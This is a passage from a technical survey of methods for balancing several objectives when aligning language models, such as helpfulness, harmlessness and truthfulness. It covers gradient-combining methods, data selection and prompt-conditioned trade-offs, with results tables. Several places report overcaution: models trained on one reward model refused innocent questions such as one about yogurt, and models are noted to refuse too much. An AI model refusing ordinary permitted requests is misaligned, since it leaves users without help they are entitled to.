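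*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains on one objective after another and removes possible conflicts in advance. After each stage, it uses a matrix decomposition to find the directions in which that stage changed the model most, and it keeps later updates out of them. If training on the first objective relied on the direction $(1, 0)$, the second objective's gradient $(-2, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$, which leaves the first objective unchanged. A gradient of $(2, 1)$ also becomes $(0, 1)$, although the full gradient would have helped both objectives. OrthAlign therefore blocks useful transfer as well as harm, whereas gradient surgery acts only on conflicts.

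The table shows what each method does with the same two gradients, $(1, 0)$ and $(-2, 1)$. All steps have the same length, so the changes are comparable.

| Method | Change in first objective | Change in second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.71 | 2.12 |
| RACO, equal weights, $c = 0.4$ | −0.40 | 1.71 |
| OrthAlign, first objective trained earlier | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.14 | 0.71 |
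| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| MGDA | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Each improvement on the first objective reduces performance on the second by a larger amount. None of the methods avoids this trade-off, and they differ mainly in the balance they reach between the two objectives.

Lin and colleagues tested OrthAlign on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, training it for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. In the results below, the helpfulness and truthfulness data come from HelpSteer2.

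| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| MODPO | 71.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 67.5 |
| OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 | 76.0 |

OrthAlign had by far the best average, but its helpfulness win rate was about four points lower than plain DPO's. Its lead comes almost entirely from harmlessness, where it was 39 points ahead. All three scores still rose from their starting values, so the method met the requirement that no objective get worse. The helpfulness gap also depends on the data. With UltraFeedback instead of HelpSteer2, OrthAlign's win rate was slightly higher than DPO's (71.6 against 70.9), but its truthfulness was slightly lower.

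The amount of space left for later objectives also affects the balance between objectives. When Lin and colleagues let helpfulness training use 26 directions instead of 12, the share of harmless answers fell from 93.8% to 81.3%. Beyond 14 directions, helpfulness changed little, staying between 63.6% and 65.8%.

Cai and colleagues tested modular gradient surgery on separate tasks, mixing maths and chat prompts in every batch. The overall score also includes instruction following and general knowledge.

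| Model | Training | Maths | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| | Surgery on the whole model | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| | Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| | Surgery on the whole model | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| | Modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

Modular surgery raised the overall score by more than four points on both models, but surgery on the whole model achieved most of that gain too. On Llama, the modular version scored slightly lower in maths than plain mixing.

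Qwen's chat gain is less reliable than it looks, because nearly nine tenths of it came from AlpacaEval 2, where the model trained on the plain mixture had done unusually badly. Just adding instruction-following prompts to the plain mixture had raised the chat score almost as much. Llama provides stronger evidence. When its training mixture included all three tasks, modular surgery improved maths from 35.0 to 36.0, chat from 22.9 to 30.5 and instruction following from 25.4 to 30.0.

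Cai and colleagues also left out one type of module at a time. Leaving out the normalisation layers caused a large drop in both maths and chat performance, although these layers contain the fewest parameters.

### MGDA-Decoupled on instruction-tuned models

Most of these experiments began with models that had received supervised fine-tuning at most. Vári-Kakas and colleagues instead started from two published instruction-tuned models, so their experiment tests more directly whether gradient methods can balance objectives in a model that already performs well on them.

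Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by its current loss before solving the minimum-norm problem:

$$\min_c\; \Big\| \sum_k c_k\, \frac{\nabla L_k}{L_k} \Big\|, \qquad c_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k c_k = 1.$$

MGDA-Decoupled then applies the weights $c_k$ to the original gradients. In the earlier example, where the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}ad^2$, with steepness $a$ and distance $d$ from the best parameters, dividing the gradient by the loss gives it a length of $2/d$. The steepness cancels out, and an objective close to its optimum gets a long rescaled gradient and therefore little weight. This removes the cause of MGDA's stall. In the problem with the circle, MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for the version that scales every gradient to length 1.

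The change also removes MGDA's guarantee that the update helps both objectives, except when the losses are equal. Suppose the improvement directions are again $(1, 0)$ and $(-2, 1)$, and the losses are 1 and 2. The weights are then 0.53 and 0.47, and applying them to the original directions gives $(-0.41, 0.47)$, which harms the first objective. All DPO losses start at $\log 2$, so the method begins as ordinary MGDA and diverges from it as the losses become unequal.

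Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained on about 49,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested on about 15,000 others. The table gives net win rates against the dataset's best answers, as judged by GPT-4o. The "unit gradients" column gives results for the version of MGDA that scales every gradient to length 1, as GAPO does with $p = 1$.

| Model | Objective | Before training | Equal weights | Unit gradients | MGDA-Decoupled |
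|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | Instruction following | 4.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| | Helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| | Truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| | Honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Instruction following | −57.4 | −53.4 | −52.7 | −52.0 |
| | Helpfulness | −61.4 | −57.4 | −56.8 | −57.1 |
| | Truthfulness | −54.9 | −51.7 | −51.0 | −51.4 |
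| | Honesty | −45.2 | −44.5 | −42.6 | −43.7 |

On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled improved all four objectives, but the gains were small and uneven. Instruction following rose by 1.9 points and helpfulness by 1.7, while truthfulness rose by 0.9 and honesty by 0.5. Only the first two gains were statistically significant. The gap between the largest and smallest gains was 1.4 points, compared with 1.3 for equal weights, so the method did not make the gains more even.

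The significance tests compare each trained model with the starting model, not with the model trained on equal weights. MGDA-Decoupled led equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points on Gemma. With 15,000 prompts, a single net win rate for instruction following has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so leads of this size could be due to chance. MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights in all eight rows of the table, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent wins, because the rows come from only two training runs per method and the four objectives overlap.

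Other methods also beat it on some objectives. Group DRO raised Gemma's honesty to 6.3, the only significant gain on that objective. Training on pairs chosen by the sum of the four scores lowered Gemma's helpfulness from 17.7 to 16.9.

Qwen's gains were larger. MGDA-Decoupled raised instruction following by 5.4 points, helpfulness by 4.3, truthfulness by 3.5 and honesty by 1.5, all significant. Equal weights produced significant gains on every objective except honesty. The honesty gain under MGDA-Decoupled came from fewer losses and more ties, since the share of comparisons that Qwen won fell slightly, from 16.9% to 16.6%.

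Scaling every gradient to length 1 barely improved Gemma, but it improved Qwen more than MGDA-Decoupled did on three of the four objectives. It also gave Qwen the most even gains, between 2.6 and 4.7 points. On overall quality, however, MGDA-Decoupled raised Qwen's net win rate by 4.7 points, compared with about 4 for the other two methods in the table.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute the small gains on Gemma to limited room for improvement. That may partly account for their size, but it doesn't explain why they were uneven. Helpfulness had the highest starting score, and so the least room to improve, yet it gained almost as much as instruction following. Truthfulness and honesty had more room but gained less. Frequent ties limit how far the honesty score can rise, but truthfulness had few ties.

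The objectives in this dataset may also conflict too little for the method to help much. All four sets of pairs come from the same answers, and honesty and truthfulness often agree. When gradients point in similar directions, a plain average already improves every objective. DPO can also hide conflicts, because a large $\beta$ pulls every objective toward the same reference model. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect a larger advantage when objectives are more strongly opposed, as helpfulness and harmlessness can be, but they did not test such a pair.

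## Choosing training examples that serve several objectives

Methods that combine gradients leave the training examples unchanged. If a preference pair favours helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, these methods can only limit the loss of harmlessness. Some researchers change the examples instead, because they think much of the conflict comes from the data rather than the optimiser.

### Pairs on which the objectives disagree

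A pair of answers conflicts when one objective favours the first and another favours the second. Lowering the DPO loss for one objective then raises it for the other, so no balancing rule can satisfy both on that pair.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found such conflicts in 18% of HelpSteer's pairs when they counted all five objectives. The share was 54% in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety questions scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. They built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and used the same training method on each. Training on more conflicting pairs led to worse results on both objectives. But training on fewer also narrowed the range of trade-offs, so models trained mainly for one objective improved less on it.

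In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of pairs. They took a Llama 3 model already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on UltraFeedback.

| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
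| Conflicting only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Agreeing only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the agreeing pairs preserved harmlessness but did little to improve helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suspect there were too few of these pairs. This may not fully explain the result, because the conflicting pairs were also only part of the dataset, yet training on them raised helpfulness more than training on the full dataset did.

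To address this, they create new pairs on which the objectives agree. They sample eight more answers to each prompt, keep only pairs in which the winner scores higher on every objective, and choose the pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. In the same experiment, 84.4% of answers were then harmless, and the helpfulness win rate was 71.1%. *VC-Soup* (2026) also filters pairs by agreement, using a score for how consistently a pair benefits all the objectives.

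Full agreement becomes rare as the number of objectives grows. If $K$ objectives ranked two answers independently, they would all agree with probability $2^{1-K}$, which is 50% for two objectives, 12.5% for four and 0.006% for fifteen. Real objectives are correlated, so they agree on more pairs than this. Even so, *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang et al., 2026) had fewer than 2,000 pairs left after requiring agreement on 15 objectives. It used a looser filter instead, which on both models tested scored slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning on all the rewards together.

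### Does the prompt limit the rewards?

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the prompt. If a user asks only how to build a bomb, no answer can both be safe and do what the user asked. Sampling more answers explores the range of rewards possible for that prompt but can't extend it.

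To test this, they sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt. On safety prompts, over 30% of answers received the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and larger samples didn't change the pattern. They also built DPO pairs from the samples. When they trained on both objectives together, the helpfulness win rate was 54.4%, 53.0% and 54.3% for the three sample sizes, compared with 68.3% for training on helpfulness alone. When they trained on one objective after the other, the win rate varied more, from 34.4% to 46.4%, and was highest with 64 answers.

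The first result is weak evidence. Sampling more answers from a model should leave the share of low-scoring ones about the same and can improve only the best answer in each group. All the answers also came from one model, so the limit could lie in the model instead of the prompt. In addition, the judge had to ignore danger and rate how fully an answer met the request, so a refusal to explain bomb-making was bound to score badly.

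Li and colleagues had their models write new answers to the original prompts, criticise and revise them, and keep those the models estimated to be better than both existing answers on every objective. On HelpSteer, the new answers scored higher on both objectives tested. On BeaverTails, they were much safer but slightly less helpful than the existing answers preferred for helpfulness. The limit therefore seems partly real for safety questions.

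Whether a training example can serve several objectives also depends on what counts as helpful. In one case from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a user wants help with a phishing website. A bare refusal scored −5.1 for helpfulness and 18.5 for harmlessness. A refusal that also offered help with collecting data legally did well on both, scoring 11.8 and 12.3.

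### Adding a second request to the prompt

Huang and colleagues' method, MORA, rewrites prompts so that one answer can earn both rewards:

1. Select safety prompts on which the model's answers have low average helpfulness.
2. Have a language model merge each one with a random harmless request, in four different versions.
3. Sample eight answers to each version, and discard versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe.
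4. In each remaining version, find the safe answer with the highest reward and the unsafe answer with the lowest. Keep the version with the largest gap, and use these two answers as winner and loser.

Huang and colleagues replaced the original safety data with 5,856 examples, each merging a request the model should refuse with one it should fulfil, and trained with ordinary DPO. For example, one prompt combines a question about how to get a legally parked car towed with a question about the thinking distortions covered in cognitive behavioural therapy.

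The results below are for Llama 3, trained first for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The helpfulness and truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback. OrthAlign, described earlier, keeps later updates out of the directions used by earlier ones.

| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
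| DPO, Xu and colleagues' agreeing pairs | 86.3 | 75.5 | 67.0 |
| DPO, MORA | 99.7 | 76.6 | 72.5 |

Huang and colleagues report gains of 5 to 12.4 percentage points over OrthAlign on single objectives in this one setting. Across two models and two datasets, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 21.2 points.

When Huang and colleagues used MORA to train for harmlessness and helpfulness together, they reported an average gain of 4.6 points over the best rival. MORA's two scores were 96.5% and 79.1%, which average 87.8%, but the published average is 86.67%. Correcting it would make the lead 5.8 points. Xu and colleagues had reported the same average and lead for their own method, against the same rivals, so the numbers may have been copied by mistake. Huang and colleagues left Xu's method out of this comparison, and MORA's lead over it would be only about 1.2 points.

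### Do the rewritten prompts test the same conflict?

In the original safety prompts, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict over a single request. MORA's merged prompts mostly avoid this conflict because they must contain two independent requests, so the model can refuse one and still fulfill the other. The model learns to refuse only the harmful part of a message, which is useful because many models refuse too much. But this leaves open how the model should handle a single request that has both legitimate and harmful uses, such as a question about lethal drug doses.

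The tests don't cover such requests either. Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on AdvBench, which contains harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions. This tests the two objectives as separate tasks, so a model could score perfectly on both by refusing every AdvBench request and answering every AlpacaEval instruction. OR-Bench, which Tong and colleagues used, would be a useful addition because it tests whether models refuse too often.

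Some conflict also remained between the stages of training. Training on helpfulness alone gave a win rate of 77.2%, but later safety training with MORA reduced it to 64.4%. When safety training came first, the win rate was 73.2%. Huang and colleagues describe the method as robust to training order because the average of the two objectives changed by only about four points. In another experiment, they kept the original safety data and added up to 5,000 merged examples, and helpfulness reached about 73% even with safety training last.

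### Choosing which labels to collect

Labelling every pair for every objective is expensive, so Vu and colleagues propose OGC-DPO. This method treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question for the judge, and selects the questions whose answers should change the model most.

Let $q$ be the probability, according to the current model, that the first answer in a pair is better. Let $p_k$ be a predictor's estimate of the probability that the judge for objective $k$ would prefer it. If the judge's label is $Y$, with 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, the DPO gradient is $(q - Y)\,h$, where $h$ depends on the pair but not on the objective. Averaging over the unknown label gives $(q - p_k)\,h$. The method ranks questions by

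$$u_k = |q - p_k| \cdot \|\phi\|_{V_k^{-1}},$$

where $\phi$ is a compressed version of $h$ with length 1, and the matrix $V_k$ records the directions that earlier labels for objective $k$ have covered. The second factor is smaller for pairs similar to those already labelled.

Suppose $q$ is 0.6, and the predictors give 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The first factor is 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, so if both directions are equally new, the method selects harmlessness for labeling first. After ten harmlessness labels in the same direction, the harmlessness score of a similar pair would fall from 0.4 to about 0.25.

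This rule tends to select conflicting pairs. No value of $q$ can match both 0.9 and 0.2, so at least one question about this pair has a first factor of 0.35 or more. The rule can also miss useful questions. If the model and an untrained predictor both predict 0.5, the score is zero, although the label could improve both. Vu and colleagues therefore choose the first round of labels at random.

The experiments ran for six rounds with 300 labels each, using reward models as judges. Every selection method used the same training procedure, the gradient correction from RACO. The table compares average rewards for random selection and OGC-DPO.

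| Dataset | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.37 → 10.72 | 8.27 → 8.71 | 9.42 → 9.66 |
| UltraFeedback | 79.69 → 80.01 | 78.05 → 78.70 | 75.22 → 75.46 |
| HelpSteer | 69.46 → 69.55 | 69.38 → 69.67 | 67.86 → 67.97 |

OGC-DPO had a higher average reward than every other method, including two other selection methods, in all nine cases. It had the highest worst-objective score for all three models on PKU-SafeRLHF and for two of the three on each of the other datasets. Its largest gain on this score was for Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it scored 7.66, compared with 5.30 for the next best method.

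On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, it beat the best rival's average reward by between 0.05 and 0.24 points, while standard deviations were as high as 0.33. Those deviations come from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so they probably understate the uncertainty. The benefit is clear only on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict.

Vu and colleagues also tried excluding conflicting pairs while keeping the number of labels the same. Average reward fell in all nine cases, which seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues' second stage trained only on helpfulness, so training on conflicting pairs did nothing to protect harmlessness. Vu and colleagues collected labels for every objective and used a training method designed to handle conflicts.

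Conflicting pairs also differ in value. The model can learn from the two phishing answers how to be more helpful while staying safe. In another conflicting pair, both answers are bare refusals with slightly different scores, and the model can learn little from either. A filter that requires agreement removes both pairs. Xu and colleagues themselves found that adding a few mildly conflicting pairs improved helpfulness with little loss of harmlessness, although harmlessness declined more when the share of these pairs exceeded about 20%.

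### Training on answers near the Pareto front

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) select single answers instead of pairs. They score every answer in a dataset and collect those that no other answer dominates. They remove these and repeat the search until they have enough. For each desired trade-off, they fine-tune a separate copy of Llama 2 7B to imitate the 100 collected answers that best match it. A second stage uses 50 more answers generated by some of the fine-tuned models.

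The match depends on a line in the space of rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the line starts at the ideal point (1, 1) and passes through (0.8, 0.2). On this line, the first objective falls short of its ideal by a quarter as much as the second. A weighted sum, by contrast, can give very different trade-offs the same total. With equal weights, answers scoring (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same weighted sum.

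On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ParetoHqD reached a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the best of five rivals, and used less than half as much computing time. Only 7% of its outputs were repetitive or extremely short, compared with 14% to 50% for the rivals. Gu and colleagues also tried picking an equally small training set by weighted sum instead of by direction. After the first stage, 6.7% of outputs were repetitive or extremely short with the weighted sum and 6.1% with selection by direction, so training on a few high-scoring answers explains most of the reduction in such outputs. Selecting by direction mainly widened the range of trade-offs.

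The method also compares rewards across prompts, but reward models trained on preference pairs don't support such comparisons. If some prompts limit how high an answer can score on all objectives at once, answers near the Pareto front will come mostly from easy prompts, and the model will see few examples of how to handle difficult ones.

### Would better data also help a plain weighted sum?

Xu and colleagues tested their new pairs with ordinary DPO and with sequential preference optimisation (SPO), which adds a term to protect the objectives of earlier stages. The scores are averages of harmlessness and helpfulness.

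| Helpfulness data | Method | Original pairs | New agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| | SPO | 64.4 | 78.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 65.7 | 73.5 |
| | SPO | 66.2 | 73.9 |

Better pairs added between 7 and 15 points, while switching from DPO to SPO added less than one.

A plain average of the rewards also works well for choosing pairs. When Xu and colleagues trained for both objectives together, DPO on the original pairs averaged 63.6, and MODPO, which builds the objectives' weights into its loss, averaged 72.2. DPO reached 82.0 when they sampled new answers and paired those with the highest and lowest average reward. Requiring the objectives to agree raised this to 86.7, so about four fifths of the total improvement over DPO on the original pairs came without requiring agreement.

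These results make it harder to attribute an improvement to a balancing method when the methods it is compared with use different data. MORA outperforms OrthAlign, for example, but it uses ordinary DPO on new prompts, while OrthAlign uses a more elaborate method on old ones. Huang and colleagues did not train OrthAlign on the merged prompts, so it is unclear how much a balancing method would still add once the data had improved. Vu and colleagues' experiments don't resolve this either, because they trained every model with RACO's correction and none with a plain weighted sum.

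## Training one model to serve many trade-offs

Better training examples can raise several scores at once, but someone still has to decide how much detail a user should give up for caution. Most of the methods so far fix that balance before or during training. With a weighted sum, a developer who wants eleven balances has to train eleven models. This took Lee and colleagues 102 GPU hours for two objectives and a 7-billion-parameter model. Developers can instead train once, or once per objective, and let the user or developer choose the balance when the model is in use. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers developed three main ways to do this: averaging the parameters of specialist models, mixing the specialists' predictions, and writing the desired trade-off into the prompt.

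### Combining specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one instruction-tuned model and train a separate copy on each reward. If $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$, the model for weights $w$ has the parameters

$$\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i.$$

A new trade-off needs only a new average, so developers can try several on sample prompts before they settle on one.

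There is no general reason to expect averaging the specialists' parameters to work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that the averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the specialists do on average. For example, if two specialists score (1, 0) and (0, 1), the model midway between them must score at least (0.5, 0.5). This tends to hold for copies of one pretrained model, which stay close together during fine-tuning, but not for networks trained from scratch. In the 2023 experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, averaging produced a slightly worse Pareto front than training a separate model on each weighted sum of rewards when the task was summarizing news, and a slightly better one when it was summarizing Reddit posts.

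Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, leave the specialists as they are and combine their predictions. The idea follows from the RLHF solution. If specialist $i$ is the best model for reward $r_i$, then $\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_i(y)/\beta}$. Raising each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying gives, for weights that add up to 1,

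$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)\Big),$$

which is the best model for the weighted sum. Computing this for every possible answer is impossible, so multi-objective decoding applies the same product to one token at a time and picks the token with the highest value. Suppose one specialist gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.3. With equal weights the products are 0.24 and 0.30, so the second token wins. With a weight of 0.8 on the first specialist, they are 0.42 and 0.30, and the first token wins.

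Parameter averaging has no such guarantee. Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases no average of the specialists is the best model for the weighted sum. In their extreme example, flipping the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the signs cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but an equal average of the original and flipped versions sets both matrices to zero. In their experiments with Llama 2 7B, decoding achieved 12.8% more reward than averaging when three objectives had equal weight. However, decoding requires running every specialist for every token.

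The same method can combine specialists for separate tasks. The table shows some results for three Tülu 2 models, which differ in training and size.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialist, 7B | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 |
| Safety specialist, 13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| General feedback specialist, 13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| All three, equal weights | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
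| All three, 75% on the coding specialist | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 |

The mixture was worse at coding than any of its component models when they were weighted equally, but better than the coding specialist alone when that specialist had 75% of the weight. Someone with a coding question would always want the second setting, so for separate tasks, a good rule for matching weights to prompts matters more than the user's preferences.

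More recent evidence also suggests that combining models does not fully replace training at the requested weights. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained MODPO models for helpfulness and harmlessness at six sets of weights. For weights in between, they tried two methods: using the nearest model, and averaging the two neighbouring models. Both helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained at the new weights.

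### Writing the trade-off into the prompt

A single model can also be trained to follow a trade-off specified in its input. In *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the prompt contains target scores. The method first scores every answer in a dataset with each reward model, adds those scores after the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to produce the answer. The model thus learns from both poor and good answers, including what an answer with high helpfulness and middling harmlessness looks like. Few answers in the dataset score well on everything, so a second stage generates new answers from prompts that request high scores, discards those that fall below a threshold on every objective, and trains on the rest.

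Users still express their preferences as weights, which the method converts into target scores. With $N$ objectives, the target for an objective with a weight of at least $1/N$ is its highest score in the data. For a smaller weight $w$, the target is a fraction $Nw$ of the way from the objective's lowest score to its highest. For two objectives with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the targets are the maximum for the first and 40% of the range for the second. Equal weights set both targets to the maximum, which may be impossible to reach when the objectives conflict. In 2024 the method's main attraction was that it used about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning with a separate run for each set of weights.

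*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which puts the objective weights in the prompt. Each training step draws random weights, adds them to the start of a prompt and samples two answers. Reward models score both answers, and the model takes an ordinary DPO step that treats the one with the higher weighted sum as preferred. On Google's PaLM 2 models, MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs than Rewards-in-Context and parameter averaging. However, Gupta and colleagues caution that weights in a prompt can guide the result but don't guarantee it.

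### Why the model learns some trade-offs badly

Training a prompt-conditioned model usually maximises its average score over the weights sampled during training. A high average can hide poor performance on some of the weights that users request. Suppose 10% of requests are hard to serve. One model scores 0.7 on the easy requests and 0.5 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.68. Another scores 0.8 and 0.4, for an average of 0.76. Training on the average favours the second model, even though it does worse on the requests that were already served worst. Lee and colleagues prove that whenever hard requests make up less than half of the total, gaining on the easy requests and losing the same amount on the hard ones raises the average.

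Drawing the hard weights more often would help, but developers don't know in advance which ones they are. Most methods draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective. With two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make every split equally likely, (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes, and (5, 5) favours splits near the middle. When Gupta and colleagues favoured the extremes for helpfulness and harmlessness, the model could write either kind of answer but nothing in between. When they favoured the middle for summaries, the model got stuck near one trade-off. Lee and colleagues also found that the best choice depended on the objectives. On dialogue data, (5, 5) was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

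### MAESTRO: training on the weights that score worst

MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, adjusts the distribution during training. It solves

$$\max_\theta \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big],$$

where $J_w$ is the average weighted sum of rewards when the prompt requests weights $w$. An adversary chooses $\alpha$ to make this as low as possible, while the model learns to make it as high as possible. Each round has four steps:

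1. Draw eight sets of weights from the current distribution. Put each in front of a prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and sample an answer.
2. Score each answer on each objective by how it compares with the other seven, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its result $R_j$ is the weighted sum of these scores.
3. Update the distribution with $\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $g_i$ is the average of $(R_j - \bar{R})(\log w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\log w_i])$ over the eight answers.
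4. Draw weights from the new distribution for 64 prompts, and train the model on them with PPO.

The quantity $g_i$ is positive if answers did well when objective $i$ had a large weight. The parameter $\alpha_i$ then shrinks, so objective $i$ gets less weight in later requests. The comparison in step 2 stops a reward with large values from controlling the adversary, though the model itself still trains on the raw rewards.

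The adversary selects weights with low scores, regardless of how much those scores could improve. In the earlier example of three models, the best available sum was 0.7 for equal weights and 0.9 for helpfulness or brevity alone. The adversary would therefore keep directing training to equal weights even when the model can't improve there, just as worst-case methods keep favouring a task that can't improve. The Dirichlet distribution reduces this problem by spreading training over a range of weights, but with two objectives it can't concentrate on two separate regions between the extremes.

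Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on Llama 2 7B. The rival methods include Bone Soups, which trains specialist models on mixtures of the rewards and then averages the models, and Panacea, which builds the reward weights into small trainable matrices inside the network. The lowest sum is a method's weighted sum on the request it serves worst. Scores are averages over five runs, and the GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

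| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Lowest sum, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, summaries | Lowest sum, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

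On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO had the best front, and its lowest sum was nearly twice that of the best rival. It did similarly well on humour and helpfulness, with a lowest sum of 1.08 against 0.67 for Bone Soups. It used 8.95 GPU hours, about the same as training one model at one fixed set of weights, which averaged 9.3.

MAESTRO did less well on summaries. Its lead in hypervolume over Bone Soups was far smaller than the variation between runs. It came third on the average weighted sum, behind Panacea and Bone Soups, and fourth on the lowest weighted sum, the measure closest to its training objective. Rewards-in-Context had the smallest gap between its best-served and worst-served requests. Lee and colleagues point out that the two summary objectives barely conflict, so there is little trade-off to learn. That explains the short Pareto front, but not why three other methods scored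 higher on their lowest sum.

MAESTRO kept its lead on harmlessness and helpfulness when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models that no method had trained on. The rescoring also revealed a fault in one of the training reward models. At high harmlessness weights, models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, because that reward model scored those refusals highly. The fault affected every method, and choosing better weights during training would not fix it.

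### Making the model respond to the weights

Lee and colleagues left MO-ODPO, the closest predecessor, out of their results because their version of it gave nearly the same answers whatever the weights. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, from July 2026, found a milder form of this problem. MO-ODPO's front was wider than Rewarded Soups' on a model of similar size, but its rewards under different weights overlapped heavily.

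The proposed remedy, MI-EPO, adds a second loss to training. After the model writes an answer $y$ for weights $w^+$, the method draws unrelated weights $w^-$ and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta_w \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, w^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, w^+)} - \beta_w \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, w^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, w^-)}\Big).$$

Training treats the first term as fixed, so the loss can fall only if the answer becomes less likely under the other weights. Different requests then lead to different answers.

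With Qwen3-8B and three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), hypervolume rose from 3.12 for MO-ODPO to 5.84, a gain of 87.2%. With only helpfulness and harmlessness, it rose from 1.68 to 1.98, a gain of 18%. The gain is larger with three objectives partly because hypervolume multiplies the gains along each objective. An even improvement of 23% per objective would produce the 87.2% gain, and 9% per objective would produce the 18% gain. The average weighted sum rose from 0.27 to 0.35 with three objectives.

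The extra loss separates the answers even when they should be nearly the same. For example, helpfulness weights of 0.5 and 0.6 call for almost the same answer, and a question about yogurt has much the same best answer whatever the weights.

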